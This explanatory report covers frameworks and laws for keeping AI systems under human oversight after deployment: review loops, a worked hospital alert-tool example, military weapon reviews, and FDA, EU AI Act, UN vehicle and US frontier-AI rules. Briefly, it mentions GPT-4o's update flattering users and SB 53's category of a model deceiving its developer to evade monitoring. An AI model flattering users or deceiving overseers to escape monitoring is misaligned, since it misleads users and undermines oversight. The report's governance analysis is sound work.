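| Loop | What people decide | Who takes part, for example | What they pass inwards | What they pass outwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Laws, policies and principles | Legislators, policymakers, lawyers | Limits on what designers may propose | Nothing, as this is the outermost loop |
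| Design | The tasks and responsibilities of people and AI | Designers, future users, ethicists | Requirements, including moral ones | Ideas for new uses that the rules may not cover |
| Development | How to build the software, train its users and organise their work | AI engineers, trainers | A tested system and trained people | Requirements that conflict or that nobody can meet |
| Operation | Whether and how to use the system for a particular task | Commanders, operators | Nothing, as this is the innermost loop | Incidents and practical experience |

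In the design loop, people have to turn a value such as safety into a requirement that engineers can build. If the requirement is to warn the operator of danger but nobody has defined danger, a programmer will have to pick a threshold and so decide how much risk other people run. Heijnen and colleagues want developers to send such gaps back to the design loop instead of filling them themselves. The development loop also includes verification and validation of the people and the AI together.

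The operation loop starts before anyone switches the system on, because a unit first has to adapt the system to the mission, for example by setting limits or training for a particular place. According to Heijnen and colleagues, discussions of responsible AI often neglect this step, and methods for it are lacking. A commander's decision not to use the system should also prompt a review of its design. Operators often can't intervene in decisions that take seconds, so control in this loop includes reviews before and after use.

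Committees and public debates already carry out much of the governance loop. However, they are often one-off, and they consider experience with particular systems mainly after an event has drawn attention to it.

The governance loop is the slowest and the operation loop the fastest, but Heijnen and colleagues set no intervals, so an organisation that wants a calendar of reviews has to work out its own. They do sort fifteen methods of control by how long each takes to affect the system's behaviour: less than ten seconds, up to a day, or more than a day. Eleven take more than a day, including methods as different as choosing training images and passing a law.

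Heijnen and colleagues state that no single method guarantees ethical behaviour over time, because people, AI and their surroundings keep changing and adapting to each other. Validation should therefore cover the results from all four loops. They acknowledge that this assumes a combination of methods leads to better behaviour than one method alone. They also call for the "comprehensive sum" of the results but don't explain how to add them up. Averaging would be a mistake, since a good result in one loop can't make up for a bad one in another.

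### Guns at a gate

Heijnen and colleagues illustrate the loops with a military base in a city. For months, attackers have driven cars full of explosives at its gate, blending in with ordinary traffic until they accelerate. The guards have very little time to react, so the commander has approved rapid-fire guns that can fire automatically at vehicles in a set zone once a guard gives the order. Space is limited, and people from the base may be inside the zone. The guns could hit bystanders, and a guard could mistake a harmless car for an attacker or an attacker for a harmless car.

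Before the guns go into use, officials review them under existing rules for weapons. Their findings lead to requirements for the guard's display and for what the guns do automatically after a fault. Trainers then teach the guards to set up and operate the guns, and the commander puts the guns into service after an evaluation. From then on, staff monitor incidents and compare them with public values. What they learn may change the training, the design or the ethical guidelines.

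The published illustration does not follow a particular incident. In a constructed one, a guard almost orders the guns to fire at a speeding ambulance. Each loop could respond differently, in ways that mostly resemble examples in Heijnen and colleagues' list of methods:

- In the operation loop, the commander briefs all guards the same day and agrees a radio signal with the ambulance service.
- In the development loop, engineers discover that the training images contain few emergency vehicles. They add more and test the software again.
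- In the design loop, the team asks why the guard had so little time. It has barriers built that force every vehicle to slow down.
- In the governance loop, policymakers reconsider whether guns may fire automatically in a city at all.

The barriers would probably help most, because they give guards more time whatever the software does. Someone who reviewed only the image recognition would have had no reason to suggest them.

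### From one mission to the next

In *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen (2024) examines the narrower problem of how lessons from one deployment reach the next. Her framework has three layers, each with controls before, during and after a weapon is used. The table shows where the Dutch armed forces' instruments fit in this framework.

| Layer | Before | During | After |
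|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Targeting process, in which the military plans its actions | Review of the whole mission |
| People and technology | Rules of engagement | A controller who directs air strikes | Report after each use of a weapon |
| Technology | Setting for how freely a weapon may fire | Guidance of some missiles in flight | Assessment of the damage |

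In the lower two layers, lessons often reach the next deployment. For example, reports on the use of weapons can change the rules of engagement because the armed forces control both. In the governance layer, there is often no link from the mission review back to the mandate. Verdiesen suggests this is because the UN or NATO writes the mandate while a national government conducts the review. The Dutch government reports to parliament when a mission ends, but a second review five years later takes place only on request. The hospital could have the same problem with a supplier, which has no duty to read the hospital's reviews unless the contract requires it.

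Autonomous weapons leave two further gaps, both in the middle column. No independent body oversees the weapon while it is in use, because the military runs the targeting process itself. If the weapon is fully autonomous, nobody controls its individual actions either.

To organise feedback, Verdiesen borrows a checklist from work at the World Bank. Its five headings are the purpose of the feedback, the people who give it and act on it, the process, the tools, and the environment, meaning the customs and institutions that affect who takes part. She applies it to an invented case in which an autonomous aircraft protects soldiers who are clearing bombs from a road. The aircraft may fire only if it is at least 99% confident that its targets belong to an enemy group. It kills three people behind a rock. The review afterwards shows that its confidence was 100% for two of them and 97% for the third.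 Outside auditors discover that the software had applied the threshold to the average, which was 99%.

The software would have passed verification against that requirement, but the review showed that the requirement did not match what people had meant by 99%. In Verdiesen's example, the developers correct it, and a weapons review committee examines the system before its next use. Several countries have such committees to check new weapons against international humanitarian law, but there is no standard procedure. She recommends creating one, with more frequent reviews for autonomous weapons.

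She defines feedback narrowly, as information on whether the system met criteria that people set before deployment. She leaves out complaints and suggestions as better suited to customers. Under that rule, a review would have missed the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, because nobody had set a criterion for it. The SOTEF loop is more useful here because any practical experience may start a review.

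### How far anyone has tested this

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the SOTEF loop or an account of its use with a working system. Heijnen and colleagues write that they are applying it to realistic cases to refine it. Verdiesen likewise states that her framework and its feedback process still need validation.

In the Netherlands, TNO leads the ELSA Lab Defence, a related project on the ethical, legal and societal aspects of military AI. The Asser Institute's *Research funding for ELSA Lab Defence project on military artificial intelligence* announces plans to test the project's method in exercises and simulations. NL AIC's *ELSA Labs magazine 2024* (2024) reports that researchers from ELSA Labs in different fields discussed a shared weakness at a conference in June 2024. They tended to study single applications, such as privacy in one decision tool, and to neglect wider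 problems such as the market power of large technology companies. This suggests that even researchers who study AI's effects on society can easily neglect the outermost loop.

*Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment, which tested ways of measuring human control but not whether repeated reviews improve anything. Participants played doctors deciding which patients get scarce hospital beds in a simulated pandemic. They felt more engaged, had more control and kept more closely to ethical guidelines when the AI advised them or handled only the patients they assigned to it than when it sorted all patients by itself on their instructions. However, they found the decisions less of a moral burden when the AI worked alone. A reviewer who only asked staff whether they were comfortable with a system could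 therefore get a misleading answer.

Some other sources offer more encouraging evidence that people who examine a system in use can find faults and fix them. Penda Health's staff discovered that their alerts came too slowly by watching clinicians at work, and Obermeyer and colleagues' outside examination of the cost algorithm led its manufacturer to help test a less biased version. Kroll and colleagues add that team training can make work substantially safer if it helps people overcome hierarchy. But none of these works compares the harm done with and without regular reviews, so they cannot show that a hospital with a review calendar will harm fewer patients.

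Researchers could test whether regular reviews reduce harm to patients by introducing them at a group of hospitals in random order. Doctors who do not know which hospitals have started the reviews could then read randomly selected patient records and count the cases of harm.

### A plan for the hospital

The hypothetical plan below adapts the four loops to the hospital's warning tool. The intervals are judgements, chosen to fit the quarterly retraining and the number of cases each group needs to see.

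| Level | Regular interval | Events that force an early review | Evidence read | People present | Decisions they may take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward (operation) | Monthly | Serious harm after a late or missing alert; a staffing cut | Response times, complaints, near misses, random patient records | Both ward managers, a day nurse, a night nurse, a doctor, a safety officer | Change ward routines; suspend the tool |
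| Model (development) | Quarterly, before a new version goes live | A drift alarm; a new laboratory analyser | Update check, silent run, results for each patient group | Two developers, a statistician, a doctor, a nurse, the safety officer | Approve, reject or roll back a version |
| Tool and its use (design) | Yearly | A problem that the ward or the developers cannot solve; a plan to use the tool elsewhere | Assurance case and open doubts, drills without the tool | Members of the first two groups, an interpreter, patients, an outside reviewer | Change the requirements, the threshold or who receives alerts |
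| Hospital policy (governance) | Every two years | A new law; a dispute about fairness; the same fault in another tool | Findings from the other levels, figures from other hospitals | Medical and nursing directors, a lawyer, an ethicist, patients, an outside reviewer | Change staffing rules, fairness limits or contracts; withdraw the tool |

Any group may restrict the tool immediately, but only the group that set a limit may relax it. Otherwise the developers could approve a version that breaks the fairness limit because the policy group will not meet for another year. Patients may lose useful warnings when the tool is restricted, so the ward should have a fallback ready, such as more frequent observations, before it suspends the alerts.

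The plan gives each group its own decisions to make because a group that can only advise may be ignored. *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023), an earlier version of the SOTEF proposal, goes further and calls for every team member to have a mandate to decide. Its team assesses the risks of unintended harm, defines goals and values, tests the system and checks it again periodically once it is in use.

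### From a complaint to a policy

Suppose a night nurse in the hypothetical hospital complains that alerts "go nowhere" during breaks. The tool sends each alert to the responsible nurse's phone, and nurses leave their phones at the desk when they rest.

At the next monthly review, the ward group looks up the night alerts of the past six months. A doctor arrived within 90 minutes of the first abnormal readings after 115 of 120 alerts, or 96%, so the hospital's indicator stayed above its threshold of 95%. But four of the five late arrivals followed alerts that came while the responsible nurse was on a break, although only 12 of the 120 alerts came during breaks.

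The ward group decides that, starting that night, nurses must hand their phones to a colleague before a break. This depends on tired people remembering to do it, so the group also refers the problem to the design group, which meets earlier than planned. The design group adds a requirement for the software to send an alert to a second nurse if nobody confirms it within five minutes. The developers apply this rule to the old records and find that it would have forwarded 30 alerts in six months, or about one every six nights across both wards, which seems tolerable. They build the change and test it with nurses. The ward times the responses again because the old timings were taken under a different arrangement.

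The design group has also noticed a staffing problem that it has no power to fix. The hospital requires three nurses on each ward at night, but if each takes a one-hour break in turn, only two are present for three hours of the night. The design group reports this to the policy group, which adopts two rules: staffing plans must count the nurses who are present, not just those on shift, and every tool that sends urgent alerts must have a second recipient. The policy group sends the second rule to the designers of all the hospital's other software, some of which may have the same fault.

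Six months later, the doctor has been late after one of 11 alerts during breaks. If a third of such alerts still led to a late visit, as before, the chance of seeing at most one late visit would be about 8%. The changes probably worked, but the ward group should keep monitoring. The safety officer also tells the nurse who complained what happened as a result of her complaint. Verdiesen's checklist includes such replies in the feedback loop, and people tire of taking part if they never see an effect.

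### Different speeds and shared responsibility

Eight retrained models can go live between two regular policy reviews, so the policy group may try to correct a fault that the developers have already fixed in a newer version. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025), a later proposal for governing AI systems through feedback, treats governance as a control problem, in which a correction based on old information can make things worse. The early reviews in the hospital's plan reduce the delay, as does letting each group solve what it can before it refers a problem upwards. Some slowness is useful, though, because if the hospital changed its fairness limit every month, developers would have no stable target and nobody could compare one version with the next.

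With four groups, everyone can also easily assume that somebody else is dealing with a problem. Kroll and colleagues call this the problem of many hands. Heijnen and colleagues let responsibility follow from the methods an organisation chooses, rather than fixing it for each kind of participant. This makes the scheme flexible but leaves nobody in charge of a problem that none of the chosen methods covers. Research on human oversight has a similar gap. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (2026) finds that many studies treat human feedback as a way to improve a model and do not specify who should intervene, when, or whom to call next.

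The hospital can deal with much of this by giving every finding one named owner and a deadline. The break-time alerts needed decisions from nurses, developers and directors, but one person, here the safety officer, should always know who has to act next. The owner's job is to follow up with them, so it would be unfair to blame the safety officer if the directors refused to act.

### Who can afford to take part

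The reviews take considerable time. If six people meet for one hour every month and two hours every quarter, and ten people meet for a six-hour yearly review and a four-hour policy review every two years, the hospital spends 200 staff hours a year in meetings. If preparation takes another 200 hours, the total is about a quarter of a full-time post. A hospital with 20 such tools would need about five posts. It could save time by reviewing policy for all tools together and by meeting less often about tools that can do little harm. Heijnen and colleagues similarly assume that higher-risk systems need more extensive moral consideration.

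Taking part is harder for some people than for others. Directors and developers attend in paid hours, while a patient may lose a day's wages and have to read an assurance case without training. Heijnen and colleagues acknowledge that time and money can keep people away, and that their scheme relies on openness and willingness to cooperate, which are rare in practice. Some groups may also stay away to protect their independence, because taking part could look like approving the result. Elands and colleagues expect a formal body, probably the government, to choose the participants, but note that no institution exists to judge whether a team represents everyone it should.

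Including patients in the reviews may change little. Kroll and colleagues cite a study of the American AI industry, which found that companies mostly used consultations to collect commercially relevant concerns. The consultations usually started late in development and rarely included people who were affected by a product without using it. The hospital can pay patients for their time, provide interpreters and invite them before it settles the requirements. It can also ask them about concrete cases, as Heijnen and colleagues suggest, because people find it hard to put their values into words. For example, a patient who has no opinion on a five-point gap in sensitivity may still have a clear view on whether a particular delay was acceptable.

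Reviews can easily overlook people who are affected by the tool but have no connection with it. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2026) argues that socio-technical evaluation concentrates on the people inside a system and underestimates fairness to those outside it. When a doctor leaves a surgical ward to answer an alert on a medical one, the surgical patients have to wait. The ward group should therefore also look at delays on other wards, and the policy group should include someone who speaks for the patients there.

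### Dissent without power

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. A few engineers had repeatedly warned that launching below the rockets' designed temperature range was more dangerous. According to Kroll and colleagues, pressure at both NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch. More information would not have been enough, because people who knew the risk had already spoken up.

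An organisation can also respond to a warning by changing the test. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department found in an internal stress test that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds. According to Kroll and colleagues, the department then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off a run on its deposits, and it collapsed.

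Appointing an official critic is a common remedy, but in experiments cited by Kroll and colleagues, a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was insincere or the others saw it as a formality. A critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. In the constructed hospital example, the outside reviewer should not depend on the developers or the ward managers for future work, and the night nurse should be able to report a problem to someone other than her manager.

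Access can be difficult if the hospital rents its model and the supplier keeps the software secret. Verdiesen proposes treating the software as a closed box and checking what people can observe from outside. Reviewers translate each value into requirements for the system's inputs and outputs and for the procedures around it, then test those requirements. They could discover the late visits during breaks this way without seeing any code. But they might not be able to explain why a model misses patients with a particular disease, so the contract should oblige the supplier to investigate.

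Deciding how much power a reviewer should have is harder, since a veto can also block good updates. Kroll and colleagues think the most important factor is whether leaders have agreed beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive, so that nobody has to reargue this under pressure. Their example is site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. Each service has an error budget, which is the amount of failure the company will accept. Once the budget is used up, new features may have to wait. Managers can usually override this, but the process is deliberately burdensome and requires a written analysis afterwards. This works partly because companies lose money when their services fail. A hospital or a supplier may gain less from caution, and may then need outside pressure, including mandatory audits, to motivate it.

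### When a breach becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found what she called the "normalization of deviance" in the decision to launch Challenger. Kroll and colleagues describe this as an organisation gradually accepting a degraded state as normal because it has had no visible consequences. Regular reviews alone do not prevent this and may even contribute to it, since each review that records a breach and lets work continue makes the next breach look more ordinary.

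Suppose the example hospital has 60 night alerts per quarter and accepts a late doctor after at most three of them, or 5%. In the next three quarters, the doctor is late four, five and then six times. The ward group notes the figures but takes no action, because each is only slightly worse than the last and no patient has been harmed. But if one late visit in 30 causes serious harm, there is a 60% chance that 15 late visits will cause none, so the lack of harm is weak evidence that the delays are safe. The group should compare each figure with the original limit and the reasons for it.

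Meetings can also turn into what Kroll and colleagues, borrowing a phrase, call "expensive but meaningless rituals", in which people complete the forms and stop looking for problems. A premortem can interrupt this routine. The group imagines that the tool has already caused a death, and each member writes down how it happened. This makes it easier to voice doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal. The hospital could also replace some reviewers every year, although new people need time to understand the ward. Counting the changes that result from reviews would be a poor way to check whether people are still looking for problems, because a group could make trivial changes to look busy, and sometimes the right decision is to change nothing.

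The most direct protection is to agree on the response before a breach occurs, as with an error budget. The response has to allow for chance, because even if the true share of late visits were 4%, which is within the limit, the ward would have more than three late visits in about 22% of quarters. Suspending the tool at night after every such quarter would be excessive, and staff would soon look for ways around the rule. The hospital could instead require an investigation after the first breach and suspend the tool at night after a second one in a row, which at that rate would have about a 5% chance of happening in any given pair of consecutive quarters.

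## What the law requires after approval

A hospital that organises its own reviews also decides how strict they are, and a supplier may gain little from being stricter. The law can require both to keep checking the system. Regulators can handle a changing system in three ways: approve only a frozen version, approve a range of changes in advance, or require a new approval after every important change. Many regimes combine these approaches, and regimes differ in who decides whether a change is important.

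### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again, so a tool retrained every quarter could need four applications a year. Since 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a separate authorisation for each, as the law firm Foley explains in *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The FDA published final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

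A plan has three parts. For the constructed hospital's warning tool, they might contain the following:

- The description of modifications lists what may change. The developers may retrain the model each quarter on newer records of adult medical patients, using the same inputs.
- The modification protocol sets out how the developers will collect data, retrain, test and release each version. It includes pass marks, such as a sensitivity of at least 75%, and what happens if a version fails.
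- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each modification, and of all of them together, and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

Assessing combined effects matters because small changes can add up, as the reviewers of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification found. A plan must also keep the device within its intended use, so the developers could not use this plan to move the tool to the children's ward or to let it order treatment.

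When the FDA approves a plan, it accepts a claim about the process that produces new versions without seeing those versions. It therefore relies heavily on the protocol's update check, which must also prevent small losses in performance from adding up over successive updates.

An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software tells a user how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. In its 2021 action plan for AI software, the FDA singled out the product's use of a predetermined change control plan. The supporting evidence included a test of users and software together, in which eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients. A plan for such a product could require another user study whenever an update changes the on-screen instructions, and accept a test on stored images for other updates.

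### What happens after a device is on sale

American manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that their device may have caused. They also have to report malfunctions that could cause one if they recurred. Hospitals have to report deaths within ten working days. These rules work only if somebody notices the failure, and people are less likely to notice when a device fails to give an alert. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, which suggests it had no settled method.

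European law demands more active follow-up. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation makes post-market surveillance mandatory, as Mirto and colleagues note. Manufacturers must systematically collect data on a device for as long as it is in use. Under the 2017 text, they must update a safety report at least once a year for devices in the higher risk classes and at least every two years for the class below. They must also report a statistically significant rise in minor incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. These reports could reveal a gradual decline that no single incident would show.

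### The EU AI Act's life-cycle duties

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include software for certain sensitive purposes, such as selecting job applicants, and AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The hypothetical hospital's tool would probably be in the second group.

Almost none of these duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

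Once the Act's requirements apply, Article 9 requires the provider, usually the developer, to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify risks from normal use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and repeat the analysis with data from the system in use.

The Act also covers feedback loops. *Article 15*, published by the European Commission, requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Predictive policing software that learned from each day's arrests would be a clear example.

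Whether the rule covers the hospital's tool is less clear, for two reasons. First, the European Commission's *Recital 128* describes continued learning as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Developers who retrain a model by hand every quarter might argue that this does not cover them, although their data pass through the same loop. Second, the rule concerns biased outputs, but a correct output can also leave a record that misleads the next model when nurses prevent the deterioration it predicted. A careful provider would treat both cases as covered, since the harm to patients is the same.

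Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release according to a written plan. The Commission was going to impose a standard template for this plan. Under the 2026 amendment, it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, so that providers can fit monitoring to their own organisation. This flexibility is useful because hospital tools and recruitment software, for example, fail in very different ways, but it will make providers' results harder to compare.

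The starting date for monitoring is unclear. The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, and the monitoring duty is in Chapter IX. But Chapter III contains the rules that define a high-risk system, so the duty probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

### When a change makes a new system

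Under the Act, a system that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as new and needs another conformity assessment, the check that it meets the legal requirements. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and if it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. This exemption resembles the FDA's change control plans.

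For most of the listed purposes, including recruitment, providers carry out a new assessment themselves. Medical devices follow the procedure in medical device law, which for many devices involves an independent body. A new assessment can also draw on earlier tests. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, cites EU guidance on product law under which manufacturers do not have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect.

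CERRE observes that providers can reduce the number of later assessments by describing a wide range of future changes in the first one. Assessors should therefore demand evidence for the whole range, because a plan that allows any retraining that "maintains performance" rules out very little.

The paper also gives a hospital example that shows the limits of assessing each product separately. Four AI systems from different suppliers pass information to one another. System A estimates a patient's risk before an operation. System C monitors patients on the ward after the operation and warns of deterioration, with tighter alarm limits for patients A has classed as high-risk. A's supplier then releases a planned update that makes A more accurate for elderly patients. The update would probably not be a substantial modification of A, and nobody has modified C.

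Suppose the update moves 60 of every 1,000 patients from the high-risk class to the low-risk class. For those 60, C now requires worse readings before it warns a nurse. Some of them may be at low risk, but C's developers set and tested its limits using the old classes. CERRE leaves open how the law should treat a risk that arises between products. The hospital may be the only party that can see all four systems, so until that question is settled, it should ask every supplier which outputs an update will change.

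A hospital can also become legally responsible for the product, because anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. If the hypothetical hospital retrained a bought model in a way the supplier had not planned, it might have to carry out the new assessment. The amended Article 25, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the original provider to supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. A provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

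A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the new rules start may keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption spares providers from reassessing all their old products at once, but it also gives them a reason not to update an ageing model when an update would make it safer.

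### Cars and aircraft

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules consist of two instruments, a regulation under which authorities approve vehicle types and a parallel text for countries with other systems. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026 as the date the rules take effect, while a summary in The Straits Times gives January 2027. The dates may belong to different instruments. Each country also has to put the parallel text into effect through its own rule-making, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

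The rules set few numerical pass marks. Sidley describes the approach as "safety assurance", in which the manufacturer has to produce convincing evidence that its vehicles are safe. The main requirements are:

- a safety management system, meaning the organisation's procedures for finding and controlling risks, which covers the vehicle's whole life and which auditors examine
- tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, with evidence that the simulations are realistic
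- a safety case, which argues from this evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk
- monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are on the road, with a device in each vehicle that records data

The emphasis on management addresses a weakness that the Tempe crash exposed, which was that Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan. It also suits software that changes often, because an audit of how a company approves releases stays relevant longer than a test of one release. However, authorities have to judge a safety argument, which takes more expertise than reading a test score, and they may judge the same argument differently. They can use in-service reports to correct a mistaken judgment, but only after the vehicles are in public use.

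UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires a manufacturer to check whether a software update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority. Minor updates can go ahead, and the manufacturer makes the initial judgement about whether an update is minor.

European aviation comes closest to freezing models after approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its machine learning guidance in March 2024. The guidance covers models that developers train before approval and then leave unchanged, and it excludes learning during operation. Developers may still retrain a model on the ground, but the new version is a design change and has to go through the approval process.

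Freezing the model is a cautious choice, but an aircraft that learned in flight would soon be using a model that nobody had tested. A freeze also prevents two aircraft of the same type from behaving differently because they have learned from different data. The drawback is that a known fault stays in service until a new version is approved. The EU AI Act does not replace this regime, because most of its high-risk rules do not apply directly to aircraft, although the Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation law.

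### Military systems

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires realistic testing before use and further testing after changes. If machine learning alters how a weapon operates, testers have to check again that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended. A weapon that learned continuously in the field could hardly meet this requirement, so the directive in effect favours software that stays fixed between occasional updates.

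A further manual, from December 2024, explains how to run operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and a guidebook from February 2025 explains how to test during development. The rules for operational testing have an advantage over most civilian rules because they include the operators in what is evaluated. US law defines operational testing as a trial in realistic combat conditions to determine whether typical military users can use a system effectively.

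Carrying out such rules takes staff, and in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational tests to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. With fewer staff, the office must test fewer systems or test each less thoroughly, while software updates make more retests necessary.

### Frontier AI

The most advanced general-purpose models, known as frontier models, face lighter rules in the United States. Three state laws require large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

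California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Before releasing a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, a developer must publish a report on the model but does not need the state's approval. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

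The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines. California's definition includes deaths or injuries that result from a loss of control over a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single event. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, would probably not have qualified as an incident, because any harm was spread over many separate conversations. Legislators had reasons to keep the definition narrow, since an agency that received every complaint about a chatbot could miss the urgent ones. But this means no one has to report the gradual effects of using these models on people.

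Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Outside audits make it harder for a company to ignore its own findings, as Silicon Valley Bank did. How much they achieve will depend on the standard auditors apply. If auditors mainly check that a developer has followed a framework it wrote itself, a company with a vague framework will pass more easily than one with precise commitments.

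### Who examines the people as well as the product

A rule can apply throughout a system's life and still cover only the product. The cut in night staff at the hypothetical hospital is a useful test because it makes the ward less safe without changing any software. The table compares what each regime requires about users with what would follow from such a change.

| Regime | What it requires in relation to users | If only the staffing or the operators change |
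|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | Evidence with intended users, where the device's safety depends on them | Usually nothing, because the device is the same |
| EU AI Act | Design that allows human oversight; trained people with authority to carry it out | The hospital must keep up oversight; a new assessment is doubtful |
| UN rules on automated driving | Safe interaction with users; clear guidance on limits | In-service reports may reveal a problem |
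| EASA guidance | Analysis of how people and AI work together | Separate rules on crews and training apply |
| US operational testing | Trials with typical military users | A retest is likely only if somebody regards it as a change to the system |
| State frontier laws | Little about particular users or workplaces | Nothing, unless a critical incident follows |

Military testing examines people and machines together most directly, but mainly at set points before and after major changes. The EU AI Act comes closest to a continuing duty for the organisation that uses a system. Article 26 requires that organisation to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, and stop using it if it presents a risk. But the formal assessment covers the product. CERRE suggests that the Commission's future guidelines could list changes to human oversight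 as ones that may affect compliance, which would bring some staffing decisions into the test for a substantial modification.

The rules on driverless vehicles leave a similar gap. The international motoring federation FIA welcomed them but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that even if a vehicle can drive itself, an ordinary driver may not know how to operate it safely. Draft guidance on the rules, listed by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, includes a part on how users and the system interact. A manufacturer can test this interaction with volunteers before release, but it has less control over what drivers remember a year later.

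A developer can narrow the gap without new legislation. If the hospital's supplier had tested the tool with three nurses on each ward at night, it could state that number in the instructions for use. In the EU, once the Act's rules apply, the hospital would be legally required to follow those instructions. If it cut the post, it would have to restore it or obtain evidence that two nurses are enough.
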